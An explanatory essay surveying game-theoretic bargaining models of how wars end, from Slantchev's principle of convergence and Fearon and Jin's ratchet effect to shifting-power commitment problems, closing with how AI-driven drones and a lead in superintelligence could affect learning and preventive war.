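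In the corrected model, B's proposals depend on how patient the two sides are. If they are very impatient, all types of B make the same acceptable proposal. If they are very patient, all types make the same unacceptable demand, so A learns nothing from it. At intermediate levels of patience, the types may make different proposals, as they do in the original Proposition 2, but for some values of the other parameters no equilibrium of this kind exists. Even when A is patient, it can still learn by making its own offers and seeing whether B refuses them.

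Slantchev maintained that the article's substantive conclusions all survived the correction. Fighting and bargaining still reveal information in the corrected model, and more patient sides still take longer to agree. But a central part of the original account, in which a moderately strong B ends the war by making a reasonable proposal, is harder to obtain than the alternatives.

### The principle of convergence

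Slantchev's main conclusion, which he calls the *principle of convergence*, is that fighting loses its use once the two sides agree on how likely each outcome of the war is. If both think that B has a 60 percent chance of winning, each can work out what further fighting is worth to it, and they can settle while the result is still in doubt.

In Slantchev's view, a government can go to war without expecting to win, if it thinks that some fighting will get it better terms. It can also stop fighting without believing that it would lose if it continued. Earlier writers on how wars end had usually thought that a ceasefire required a clear military trend that led one side to expect defeat.

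The correction makes it clearer that A does not have to be certain of B's type. In the numerical example, when A holds six objectives, it prefers to test B with a low offer only if it thinks the chance that B is strong is 30 percent or less. Above 30 percent, A concedes 68, even if it still thinks B is probably the weaker type. If A's estimate starts at 10 percent, winning a battle lowers it to 2 percent. Losing raises it to 27 percent, and A still makes a low offer. A second defeat would raise the estimate to about 56 percent, so A would stop testing and settle.

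How long this takes depends on how much the types differ in strength and how patient the two sides are. If the types are nearly equal, A saves too little by telling them apart to justify the delay. If they differ widely, both A and a strong B have more to gain by holding out. Governments that care a lot about the future also have more to gain by holding out, so Slantchev suggests that stable governments are harder to settle with. In many other models of international politics, by contrast, concern for the future makes cooperation easier.

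He also argues that behaviour in the negotiations reveals more than results on the battlefield. In the three-type example in Slantchev's correction, A initially believes that B is weak with probability 0.60, moderately strong with probability 0.36 and very strong with probability 0.04. A would win 95, 75 and 15 percent of battles against these types. If B refuses an offer that any weak B would accept, the probability that B is weak drops to zero. If the two sides fight a battle instead, A will probably win, and that probability rises only to 0.67. A learns more from an unexpected defeat, but the probability that B is weak is still about 0.19.

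The comparison slightly understates what battles contribute. B's refusal is informative only because a battle follows it, and a weak B would lose that battle 95 percent of the time. So Slantchev's claim does not mean that diplomacy without fighting would reveal more than battles do.

The correction also narrows the claim, because when both sides are patient, A learns nothing from B's demands but does learn from B's replies to A's offers. Slantchev acknowledged in 2003 that bargaining reveals so much in his model partly because the rules force each side to make a proposal on its turn. Real governments can refuse to talk, and he thinks they often put off negotiations until an armistice because proposals would reveal too much.

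The principle itself seems to depend less on the rules. Slantchev points out that versions of it also follow from Filson and Werner's model, from Powell's, and from Smith and Stam's, although the four models make different assumptions about who can make offers and what each side learns from them. All four models leave out ways the war itself could change the two sides' strength, such as a new weapon introduced halfway through. Slantchev notes that such a weapon could either prolong or shorten the fighting.

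### Who gains from uncertainty

In the two-round example, a weak B gains a great deal because A doesn't know its strength. If A knew that B was weak, its opening offer would be 19 and its last offer 30. If A knew that B was strong, it would open with 52 and avoid the fighting.

| | A knows B's type | A does not know B's type |
|---|---|---|
| Weak B receives | 19 | 43 |
| A receives, facing a weak B | 81 | 57 |
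| Strong B can expect | 52 | 52 |
| A can expect, facing a strong B | 48 | 38 |

A weak B's gain comes entirely from A's share. Against a strong B, the round of fighting wastes 10, and A bears the whole loss. A strong B is no worse off than if A had known its type, but only because A makes all the offers in this example and would never offer a strong B more than B could get by refusing.

A's uncertainty also hurts a strong B when B can make proposals of its own. In Slantchev's numerical example, if it is B's turn to propose while A holds six objectives, a strong B would get 71 if A knew its type. Because A doesn't, a strong B has to make a demand that A rejects, fight, refuse A's next offer, and fight again, which leaves it with an expected 63. The weaker type expects 56, compared with 26 if A knew its type. The weaker type gains this much because A takes any refusal of its offer as proof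 that B is strong. If the weaker type sometimes refused too, as in the bluffing version of the two-round example, it would gain less from refusing.

These gains help explain why a state might fight a stronger opponent even when it would almost certainly lose if neither side gave way. Slantchev argues that a weak state can do well by fighting briefly and then settling, provided the stronger state thinks its opponent may be a little stronger than it really is. The weak state's leaders don't have to be irrational or desperate, or believe that they could win. Slantchev quotes Clausewitz, who makes a similar point about giving the stronger side "doubts about the future". He expects the same incentives to lead powerful states to look for ways to reveal their strength, and weak or moderately strong states to resist any arrangement that would reveal theirs.

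## If fighting reveals strength, why do some wars last for years?

In Slantchev's numerical example, A stops testing B and settles after losing two battles. Real wars often last much longer. In *How Does It End?*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that 26 percent of interstate wars since 1946 ended within 30 days and another 25 percent within a year. The rest lasted more than a decade on average, with sporadic clashes.

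The principle of convergence gives a condition for ending a war, but not how long the two sides will take to meet it. In the autumn of 2022, the political scientist Hein Goemans told the University of Rochester that he expected the war in Ukraine to last "at least another year, maybe two", because both sides still had ideas to test before their expectations were likely to converge. The war entered its fifth year in February 2026 (Saradzhyan, 2026).

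Slow or confusing battles cannot fully explain long wars, because governments can make offers every week. Powell found that uncertainty about capability can make a battle unavoidable no matter how quickly governments make offers, but he did not work out how much fighting could follow.

### Buying peace and buying a used car

Suppose the owner of a car knows whether it is good or bad, and the buyer does not. The owner wants at least $6,000 for a good car and $3,000 for a bad one. The buyer would pay up to $8,000 for a good car and $5,000 for a bad one. In either case some price would suit both. But an offer of $5,500 attracts only the owner of a bad car, so the buyer pays $500 more than the car is worth to him. Economists often call this the lemons problem, after the American word for a bad car. George Akerlof made it famous in 1970.

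Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, treat A as a buyer of peace. In the running example, the bargaining range is 30 to 50 for a weak B and 60 to 80 for a strong B. These ranges match the prices of the two cars in hundreds of dollars.

Economists call this *interdependent values*, because B's private information also determines what war is worth to A. If A offers 55, only a weak B accepts. A then keeps 45, but now knows it could have expected 50 from fighting. *Ex post regret* means finding out, once an offer is accepted, that war would have been better than the deal. In the example, A regrets any offer between 50 and 60 that a weak B accepts.

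Uncertainty about resolve creates no such deals, because war is then worth the same to A whichever type of opponent it faces. A might find that it had conceded more than it needed to, but it would still be better off than if it had fought.

A can learn about B's strength before they settle, by fighting on instead of conceding enough to end the war, whereas a car buyer discovers the car's quality only after the sale. Fearon and Jin compare learning during the war to haggling over a used car while driving it across the country.

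### Offers that A would rather not see accepted

In Fearon and Jin's model, side A makes side B an offer. If B refuses, they fight for a short period, and either side may win outright. If neither does, A makes another offer. Both sides must keep any deal that B accepts. Fearon and Jin describe the sides as a government and a rebel group, but the model also covers two states. Powell had fixed the time between battles. Fearon and Jin let it shrink along with the time between offers, and asked how long the war could still last.

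A starts low and raises its offer as the war goes on. A strong B waits for 60. A weak B compares the current offer with the 60 it would get by holding out, which it may not survive to receive. Let ρ be the rate at which both sides discount the future, and λ the rate at which a fight against a weak B produces a winner. If *t* years remain before A offers 60, a weak B is indifferent between fighting on and accepting

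30 + 30 × *e*^(−(ρ + λ)*t*).

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent a year and a fight to the finish lasts one year on average, so λ is 1. A weak B would then accept 43 now if A were going to offer 60 in 9.3 months, 50 if that offer were 4.6 months away, and 57.5 if it were one month away.

During the last 4.6 months, A's offers are in the range it would regret. A would like to stop at 50 and wait for a weak B to give in. But as in the two-round example, a weak B would bluff if refusing were enough to get an offer of 60. A could jump straight to 60, but it still thinks B is probably weak. So it keeps raising its offer slowly, risking a bad deal with a weak B to reach a good one with a strong B.

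This makes sense for A only if a weak B hardly ever accepts these offers, because if it often did, A would do better to offer less. A therefore learns very little from each refusal. When A is unsure only of B's costs, A gains from every acceptance, so it wants a quick deal and the Coase conjecture holds.

Fearon and Jin summarise the difference in a ratio, *R* (their notation is *A*). It divides what A and a weak B would save by not fighting by the difference between the least that a strong B and a weak B would accept. In the running example,

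*R* = (50 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 0.67.

When *R* is below 1, there are deals that A would regret. When it is 1 or more, there are none, and the war shrinks to nothing as offers become more frequent. In the variant about resolve, *R* is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. The time that A's offers take to climb through the range of regret is

*T* = log(1/*R*) ÷ (ρ + λ),

where log is the natural logarithm. In the example *T* is 0.405 ÷ 1.05 years, or 4.6 months.

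The maximum length of the war depends on *T* and on whether A learns from the fighting itself. If a strong B tends to survive longer than a weak one, the war lasts at most *T* when offers are very frequent. If both types survive equally well, A can learn only from B's replies, and the limit is 2*T*. The economists Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang had already proved the second result for buyers and sellers. In both cases, A must start out fairly confident that B is weak, because otherwise A offers 60 at once.

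Suppose that both types of B survive equally well and that A initially sees a 75 percent chance that B is weak. A first offers B about 43, which a weak B accepts one time in three. If B refuses, A lowers its estimate to two thirds. At that estimate, a fight to the finish is worth 40 to A, the same as it would keep by conceding 60, so A has no reason to hurry. A's estimate then barely changes while its offer rises to 60, which takes 9.3 months. There is a 54 percent chance that one side wins outright before then.

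If A also learns from the fighting, each month that B survives makes A more pessimistic. Fearon and Jin find that a weak B then also accepts offers at a higher rate, so A learns faster both from the fighting and from B's responses to offers. Wars become more likely to start, but they are shorter and more of them end in a deal.

### How long the calculated wars last

Fearon and Jin calculated how long wars last under several sets of assumptions. The table shows five of these sets, assuming one offer a month. The durations cover only cases in which B refuses A's first offer and war breaks out.

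| What A does not know | *R* | Chance of war | Mean duration | Longest possible | Wars that end in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's costs only | 1.5 | 58% | 2 months | 3 months | 84% |
| B's costs, and whether its odds of victory are 51% or 49% | 0.77 | 78% | 4.4 months | 9 months | 65% |
| B's costs, and whether its odds of victory are 75% or 25% | 0.06 | 26% | 1 year | 5.2 years | 3% |
| B's costs, and whether it can be defeated at all (a weak B lasts 1 year on average) | 0.06 | 77% | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 73% |
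| Whether B can be defeated at all (a weak B lasts 3 years on average) | 0.03 | 87% | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 69% |

In every row, A initially believes there is a 75 percent chance that B is weak, and both sides discount the future at 5 percent a year. The prize yields 100 a year in peacetime. During fighting, A receives 30 a year, a strong B receives 50 and a weak B receives 10. The last row is an exception, with A and both types of B receiving 45. In the first three rows, a fight to the finish lasts one year on average.

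The first two rows differ only by a small uncertainty about the odds of victory, but it more than doubles the mean duration. When A is unsure only of costs, a strong B insists on about 50, and A would concede about 51 even to a weak B. With the two-point difference in the odds, a strong B insists on about 51, and A would concede only about 50 to a weak B. This creates a range of regret one point wide, which is enough to make A's offers stall. If A makes an offer every day instead of every month, the war lasts at most three days when A is unsure only of costs, but still averages more than three months when A is also unsure of the odds.

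War is less common when the types differ greatly in their odds of victory, because a weak B usually accepts one of the first offers. But of the wars that do start, 97 percent end in military victory, and the negotiations have almost no effect on how long the wars last.

The last two rows describe an insurgency in which the rebels cannot overthrow the government, and the government does not know whether it can crush them. The government learns from the rebels' survival, but the war still lasts 1.2 and 3.4 years on average in the two cases. Making offers weekly shortens these averages only to 1.0 and 3.0 years. If the government in the fourth row initially puts the chance that the rebels are weak at 50 percent instead of 75 percent, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.75 years, because more of the wars are then against strong rebels, who hold out until they are offered terms they will accept.

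Fearon and Jin consider the model too simple to calibrate, and some of the long durations follow fairly directly from their assumptions. If even weak rebels can hold out for three years on average, we should expect the war to last about that long. The more important finding is that offers do not end the war sooner. The assumption that a strong B can never lose also fits a guerrilla war in remote mountains better than a war between two armies.

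### When accepting an offer reveals weakness

So far we have assumed, as the convergence models do, that both sides keep whatever they agree, so A has had to keep a deal at 55 even after learning that B is weak. But states have no court to enforce their deals, and nobody can stop A from going back to war. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) drops the assumption, and Fearon and Jin developed the idea further. In their version, after B accepts a deal, A can either carry it out or keep fighting.

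A would break a deal between 50 and 60 if only a weak B would accept it. If a weak B accepted an offer below 50, it would show that it was weak, and A could then push it down to 30, all B can expect from a fight to the finish. If B refuses, it can still expect 30 from fighting, plus some chance of surviving until A offers 60. A weak B therefore refuses everything below 60. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, because one concession leads to demands for more.

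A might try to pay a weak B enough in advance to make up for worse terms later. Fearon showed that this fails when offers are frequent, because the payment would have to be so large that a strong B would also take it and then go back to war.

A therefore has no reason to make a serious offer. The two sides simply fight, and A revises its beliefs only because B is still there. Suppose that a fight to the finish lasts one year on average against a weak B and two years against a strong one. Each year without a winner then multiplies A's odds that B is weak by about 0.61. If war is worth the same to each side as before, A will offer 60 once those odds have fallen to about even. Starting from odds of three to one, this takes

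log(3 ÷ 1.05) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2.1 years,

where 1 and 0.5 are the yearly rates at which fights against a weak and a strong B produce a winner. With binding deals and very frequent offers, the same war could last no more than 4.6 months.

The more confident A is at the start that B is weak, the longer it will fight before conceding. If A starts out 99 percent sure, it will fight for 9.1 years before conceding. Few wars would last that long, because a weak B would almost certainly have lost by then. But a strong B has no quick way to change A's mind.

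How long the fighting lasts depends heavily on how A would treat a B that had revealed its weakness. Fearon and Jin also solved the case in which a weak B could then hold out for 50, the most that A would concede to it, instead of being pushed down to 30. In that case, A begins with a quick series of serious offers, up to 50, which a weak B may accept. If B refuses them all, the two sides fight without serious offers until A is ready to concede 60. In the example, this takes 4.6 months instead of 2.1 years.

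The prize can be divided, but a weak B cannot safely accept a compromise. Neither side seriously proposes one, so the prize might look indivisible to an outsider. Fearon and Jin offer B's problem as an explanation for a pattern historians report in many wars, in which both sides hold to incompatible demands for a long time and then suddenly begin to negotiate.

Fearon's 2007 model also suggests that wars should last longest when a weak B is neither very hard nor easy to defeat. If even a weak B is very hard to defeat, A would have to fight for a long time to learn anything, so it concedes early. If a weak B is easy to defeat, the war is soon over.

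Fearon believed in 2007 that binding deals would make the delay disappear as offers became more frequent. He and Jin later found that binding deals would only shorten it. Even so, he was right that private information and commitment problems are hard to separate. A's problem in the ratchet model is that it cannot promise to ignore what it would learn from B's acceptance. Most work on commitment problems concerns shifts in power, but this promise would be hard to keep even if neither side's strength ever changed.

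### Could better rules for negotiating prevent the war?

In all these models A makes every offer, which leaves open whether a mediator or different rules could let B prove its strength without fighting. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, studied all possible negotiating procedures, modeling war as a single lottery. They found that uncertainty about the other side's strength makes peace much harder to guarantee than uncertainty about its costs, which may do relatively little harm.

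Baliga and Sjöström (2026), in *Long Wars*, reach a similar conclusion for a war that lasts until one side collapses or the two sides agree. A concedes a large share only after B has fought long enough to show its strength. They derive a lower bound on the war's expected duration using mechanism design, which works out the best result any set of rules could achieve when people act in their own interest. They still assume that deals are binding, which makes their result harder to dismiss than the ratchet effect.

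The bound depends on what Sjöström (2023) calls the "lemons condition" in the working-paper version. A must prefer fighting to the finish over making an opening offer generous enough for both types of B. In the running example, A prefers to fight when it believes the chance that B is weak is above two thirds. When the condition holds, the expected amount of fighting cannot shrink to zero, even if talks are instant and free. In a seminar abstract, Baliga and Sjöström (2023) state the result in terms of a strong B: if A is confident enough that B is weak, there is no moment at which a strong B is certain to accept an offer.

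Fearon and Jin's analysis of a mediator suggests roughly how large the minimum might be. Their mediator can hold both sides to any deal, and if they reject the procedure they must fight to the finish. Suppose again that such a fight lasts a year on average against either type. The best procedure gives about 56 at once to a B that admits to being weak. A B that claims to be strong must fight for 1.8 months before getting 60, which is just long enough to deter a weak B from lying.

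Averaged over the two types, the fighting lasts only about 12 days. Some war is unavoidable in this example, but most of the 9.3 months the war could last under Fearon and Jin's rules comes from the way the two sides bargain. The mediator shortens the fighting by making A give a weak B more than 50, which A regrets. If A could refuse such a deal, a weak B would get 50 and a strong B would have to fight for 4.6 months.

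### Standing firm in continuous time

The convergence models divide the war into turns. However short the turns are, a side that refuses an offer has to wait for the next turn. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois, 2012) removes the turns and lets each side make, change or accept an offer at any moment. Each side then holds to an extreme position for much of the war instead of making gradual concessions, hoping the other will give in. The rivals become less uncertain about each other over time, but they do not use what they learn to narrow their differences.

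Langlois and Langlois explain that making the turns extremely short does not have the same result as removing them, because even a very short turn imposes a fixed wait on anyone who refuses an offer, which is a reason to accept now. Without turns, each side chooses how long to wait, so that reason disappears. Their model leaves out uncertainty about capability. It describes the fighting with Lanchester's equations, which calculate how two forces wear each other down, and including that uncertainty would have required adding an element of chance.

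### Uncertainty about the wish to conquer

In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils (2018) model a different kind of uncertainty. A may know B's strength but not how much B wants to conquer A outright. If A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this has exactly the same effect as uncertainty about B's chance of victory. The effects differ when the two sides bargain while fighting.

Refusing an offer reveals B's type when holding out hurts some types more than others. In the two-round example, a weak B settled for less than a strong one because it was more likely to collapse before the next offer. But two types of B may have the same army and suffer the same losses, even if only one strongly wants conquest. If both are equally likely to collapse, both will hold out for the same offer, and A learns nothing when they refuse a lower one. Spaniel and Bils find that the types never fully separate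 and that the war lasts longer without benefiting anyone. They suggest that this may help explain why territorial disputes differ from other disputes, and why civil wars differ from wars between states.

Even when A wants to measure strength, it may misjudge how close the war is to ending. In Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman's *Rational Quagmires*, a government fights rebels whose strength wears down during the war. The government may keep fighting after early failures because it has become more optimistic, whereas in Fearon and Jin's model the rebels' survival only makes the government more pessimistic. Reducing the government's uncertainty can make war more likely.

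### What a defender of convergence can answer

In the ratchet model, A fights until B's survival has changed A's beliefs about B's strength, and then makes an offer that B accepts. A defender of the principle of convergence could point out that these wars still end because of what the two sides learn. But when the war ends, the two sides still disagree about its likely outcome. In the example, A concedes 60 while still thinking that B is about as likely to be weak as strong, and B knows which it is. A settles because learning more is no longer worth the extra fighting. The principle still holds if this counts as fighting losing its use, but then it does not require much convergence.

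The claim that negotiations reveal more than battles do is harder to defend. If even a weak B is afraid to accept any offer, A learns nothing from a refusal and has to rely on the fighting. Slantchev came close to this in his correction, where patient opponents hide their type by making impossible demands even though deals are binding. He had also noted in 2003 that states can manipulate their offers but not the results of battles, which is a good reason for A to trust the battles more.

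A defender of the original models could also question whether states can break agreements so freely. A government may worry about its reputation, an outside power may guarantee the deal, or territory that has changed hands may be hard to retake. If these constraints make A keep a deal that it regrets, the war in the example shortens from 2.1 years back towards 4.6 months. But the defender would have to show that the constraints were present in a particular war, because the models only assumed that both sides would keep their word.

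The result in continuous time is easier to answer. Governments need time to get new terms approved, so a fixed wait after a refusal is plausible. Langlois and Langlois leave out uncertainty about capability, so their model does not test whether battles can settle a disagreement about strength. Spaniel and Bils's result is harder to answer. A defender can reply that only beliefs about strength were supposed to converge, but A may not know whether it is unsure of B's strength or of B's aims.

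Fearon and Jin argue that fear of a shift in power after a settlement can't by itself explain the longest wars. That fear alone should produce fights to the finish, yet many long wars end in negotiated settlements. They also distinguish their ratchet model from one in which two governments are too optimistic. Over-optimistic governments should adjust their terms gradually as the results of battles come in, while in the ratchet model the terms stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. An outside power could help over-optimistic governments by giving them better military analysis, but if a weak B is afraid to accept a deal, someone has to guarantee that A will not use B's acceptance against it.

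## What if strength changes while the fighting goes on?

Most of the models so far assume that B is either weak or strong and stays that way until the war ends. A can then combine the evidence from every battle, because each one tests the same army. If B fits its weapons with a new guidance system halfway through the war, A's earlier observations become a poor guide to later battles. A change that both sides expect creates a different problem, because the side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's deal.

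### Evidence that goes out of date

The effect of ageing evidence is easiest to calculate with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding. In the earlier example, where a strong B wins 60 percent of battles and a weak B wins 40 percent, a victory for B adds log 1.5, or 0.405, to A's log-odds that B is strong, and a defeat subtracts the same amount. If B is strong, A's log-odds rise by an average of (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.405 = 0.081 per battle.

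Suppose that 5 percent of this total is lost between battles, which moves A back towards even odds. Near even odds, this is roughly how Bayes' rule would treat old evidence if B had a one in forty chance of switching type between battles. If A starts at even odds and every battle adds the average 0.081, the total stops growing at

0.081 ÷ 0.05 = 1.62,

because each battle then only replaces what A has just lost. Log-odds of 1.62 correspond to a probability of about 83 percent. Without the loss, A would reach 83 percent after 20 battles and 99 percent after 60. With it, A never gets past 83 percent, however long the war lasts. In a real war the results would vary, so a run of victories for B could push A's confidence higher for a while.

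The ceiling depends on how much each battle teaches and how fast the evidence ages:

| Lost between battles | Strong B wins 55%, weak B 45% | Strong B wins 60%, weak B 40% | Strong B wins 70%, weak B 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 60% | 83% | over 99% |
| 10% | 55% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | 53% | 60% | 84% |

A ceiling of 83 percent can still allow a settlement. In the single-offer example, A concedes 60 once it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to be strong. But if A loses more than 20 percent of its evidence between battles, it will reach that 60 percent threshold only when B has an unusually good run.

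The ceiling depends on how much changes between one battle and the next. If A loses 5 percent of its evidence per battle, half of that evidence is gone after about 14 battles, or roughly three months of weekly fighting. If the two sides fight once a month while technology changes at the same speed, A loses about 20 percent of its evidence between battles, and the ceiling falls from 83 to 60 percent.

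### Drones, jamming and new AI models

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes one such change in the war in Ukraine, where Ukraine reportedly overcame Russian jamming of the radio links that its pilots used to steer drones. While the drone is still beyond the jammers' range, the pilot hands control to a computer vision model, which locks onto a patch of pixels that shows the target and steers the drone towards it without a radio signal. Earlier attacks had tested Ukrainian radio links against Russian jammers, so their success rate was poor evidence of how well drones would do once they no longer needed a link.

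Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but the old evidence stopped being useful when the American startup Auterion and the Ukrainian firm Vyriy Drone began to mass-produce cheap drones that had it. An observer who tracked only new inventions would have missed that change.

AI companies now replace their models every few months. If an army changed models every three months, and each change made half of A's evidence irrelevant, A would lose about 5 percent of its evidence between weekly battles.

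However, the release dates of commercial models are only a rough guide to changes in military strength. A new model makes no difference in battle until the armed forces build it into a working system, and Grossman and Goldman report that such projects often fail, partly because the organisations that build the models are separate from those that put them to use. They add that an army does not always need the newest model, because smaller, specialised ones found some of the same software flaws that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found in the spring of 2026. Other changes happen much faster than model releases, and they mention cyber-threat detection models that operators could update daily or even hourly.

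Some of what A learns will last longer. B's population and factory capacity change slowly, and perhaps its ability to adapt does too. If B keeps finding a way round A's countermeasures within weeks, A learns that B adapts quickly, which is useful to know even though each particular method soon disappears. But if B adapts quickly, it may also be much stronger next year, which gives A a reason to worry about any deal it makes now.

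### A side that expects to grow stronger

Now suppose that neither side is uncertain about anything. The prize yields 10 a year for ten years, and war costs each side 10. The winner of a war takes all of the prize's remaining yield. B has a 0.4 chance of winning a war fought this year and a 0.7 chance of winning one fought next year or later.

War now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would gain from any deal that gave A between 50 and 70 over the ten years. But next year war will be worth 0.7 × 90 − 10 = 53 to B, so B will insist on at least 53 of the remaining 90. Even if B lets A have the whole 10 this year, A can count on no more than 10 + 37 = 47, which is less than the 50 it expects from war now, so A does better to attack at once.

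Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the general condition. War is certain if one side's value of war rises by more than the *bargaining surplus*, the amount the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, B's value of war rises by 23 and the surplus is 20. If B's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, its value of war would rise by 14, and B could buy A off. B could also keep the peace if the original increase came in three yearly steps of 0.1, because the two sides could adjust the terms after each step.

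*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the same mechanism explains why states attack to gain the advantage of striking first. A state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so power immediately shifts against it.

### Peace through destruction

Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total victory for either side, according to *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007). If the two sides in such a war fought because neither could trust a deal, something about the fighting must have made a deal trustworthy. In the learning models, fighting removes uncertainty, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev looked for a mechanism that works when there is no uncertainty to remove.

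In the model, two sides with limited resources dispute a prize. In each period they can divide everything they own, including the prize, in any way they like. Each then decides whether to attack. If neither does, the war is over. If either attacks, the battle uses up both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse, leaving the other with everything. Either side may collapse if both attack, but if only one attacks, only the side it surprises can collapse. Since either side can attack immediately after a deal, a deal brings peace only if neither would gain by breaking it.

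In the numerical example, each side starts with 30 units and the prize is worth 12, for a total of 72. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and each battle has an 18 percent chance of being decisive. If both sides survive 12 battles, they make peace in the thirteenth period.

The reason they cannot stop one period earlier is that they both know they will stop in the next. In period 12 there are 50 units left. Suppose the sides agree to take 25 each, and one of them then launches a surprise attack. It has an 18 percent chance of winning the 48 units that remain after the battle. If it fails, the two sides make peace in the next period and it gets 24. On average the attack is worth

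0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3,

which is more than the 25 it would get by keeping the deal.

In period 13 there are 48 units left, or 24 each. This time a failed surprise attack would lead to up to six more battles, because the next chance for peace is in period 20. That makes the attack worth slightly less than 24, so both sides keep the deal. If they could credibly threaten to fight to the end, they could have made peace from period 6 onwards. But neither would believe the threat, since both would want to settle at the next opportunity.

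Neither side learns anything during this war. They agree about its likely course from the beginning and still fight, so agreement about the likely outcomes is not always enough to end a war, contrary to the principle of convergence. As the fighting goes on, less is left to capture, so a surprise attack gains less and the threat of a few more battles becomes enough to deter one. The later chances for peace, in periods 20, 24, 27 and 29, come closer together for the same reason.

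By the time they make peace, the two sides have together spent 24 units fighting over a prize worth 12. Each ends up with 24, when it could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the start. In most wars in the example, one side would collapse before then, because the chance that both survive 12 battles is 0.82 to the twelfth power, or about 9 percent.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that their result also applies to other rapid shifts of power, because these work in the same way as a surprise attack. This seems less certain when a side is growing stronger through new technology. For the result to hold, battles would have to destroy whatever that growth depends on, but fighting might speed up the side's research instead.

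### When A is unsure what B will become

*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines uncertainty and shifting power in a single model. In this model, removing uncertainty through fighting can prolong a war. A side may also increase its war aims as it becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

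In the ten-year example, suppose A knows that B has a 0.4 chance of winning today, but not whether that chance will rise to 0.6 or 0.7. Peace is worth at most 56 to A if B's chance rises to 0.6 and 47 if it rises to 0.7, while war now is worth 50 in either case. A can therefore accept a deal as long as it thinks the larger rise is less than two-thirds likely. If the fighting shows that B's engineers are better than A had thought, A's estimate may go above two thirds, and A will then refuse every deal that B can credibly offer. This differs from the earlier models, in which evidence of B's strength made A more willing to concede.

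Wolford and colleagues conclude that the patterns in the pure learning models should appear only when there is no problem of shifting power. This limits how far those models apply to a war in which both armies are changing quickly.

Powell suggests a sequence in which both information and commitment problems matter. Early in a conflict, offers and fighting can reveal an opponent that the state is willing to satisfy, and the war then ends fairly soon. A long war follows when the state becomes confident that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Powell notes that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, which seems too long for the two sides to remain ignorant of each other's strength. But he calls shifting attention from information to commitment a research "bet", because no theorem rules out long wars caused by private information.

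### Broken promises and the price of a deal

A promise that a state cannot be trusted to keep does not always lead to war. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) let A withdraw an offer after B accepts it. They found that A would not ask for more, because an offer that only a weak B accepts already gives B no more than it could get by fighting. That result depends on the states dividing a single prize once.

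In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) studied a dispute with two rounds, in which A can demand more in the second round if B has shown weakness in the first. B expects this and asks for more at the start. For example, a B that would accept 40 in each round under a binding deal might ask for 50 in the first if it expected only 30 in the second. Leaving aside any discount for delay, B gets 80 either way, so the risk of war is the same.

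Such compensation works only if the state offering it has enough to give. In the ten-year example, B could give A no more than 10 in the first year, which was too little to make up for what A would lose later. Debs accepts that commitment problems can cause war when the shift in power is large. His model also has only two rounds, so it leaves out the very frequent offers that made unenforceable deals so damaging in Fearon and Jin's model.

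Debs finds that a large imbalance of power may cause war when A is unsure of B's capability. The more unequal the two sides are, the more likely a round of fighting is to be decisive. If A is the stronger side, it is then tempted to make a low offer and fight if B refuses, because B may collapse, in which case A won't have to concede anything in the second round.

When each side is unsure of both the other's capability and its resolve, both can have reason to be optimistic. The stronger side hopes that its opponent is too weak to survive the first round, while the weaker side hopes to survive and then get a better offer from an opponent tired of the war. Debs applies this to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945. The American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and Japanese officials thought an American surrender was almost impossible, but they hoped that American public opinion would turn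 against the war. Early Japanese victories could show that Japan was able to fight, but Japan could learn much less from them about how long Americans would be willing to continue.

### What a lead in AI would do

By one argument, commitment problems are the larger danger when the growing strength comes from AI. The first state to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, might outgrow the rest of the world, invent decisive new weapons, or become able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate. States normally have some reason to keep treaties because others can punish cheating. Nobody could punish a state with that much power, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. They might happily accept a share of the wealth from superintelligence, but because they could not rely on getting it, they might attack first.

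In the ten-year example, suppose that from next year on B would be certain to win a war at no cost to itself. B could then take the remaining 90, so A can get at most 10 from peace. A would rather fight now if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. Perfect knowledge of B's present strength would not remove this reason to fight, and learning how close B was to superintelligence might make A more willing to attack.

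The argument depends on a very large and sudden shift. Powell doubts that such shifts are common, partly because a state that is falling behind can spend more on its own forces. The argument also depends on how much A would lose by fighting. If A's losses from a war now would exceed 90, as they might in a nuclear war, A would not attack even if it were certain to win.

Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that some technologies are too powerful for a rival to offset by spending more on its old weapons. Maori tribes without muskets, for example, could not make up for the lack with more men. In their model, a state that already has a new technology is more likely to go to war to stop a rival from getting it if the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and lasting. When neither side has the technology yet, war is more likely if one is much better placed to get it than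 the other. Two states about equally close to superintelligence would therefore have less reason to fight than a leader and a state far behind.

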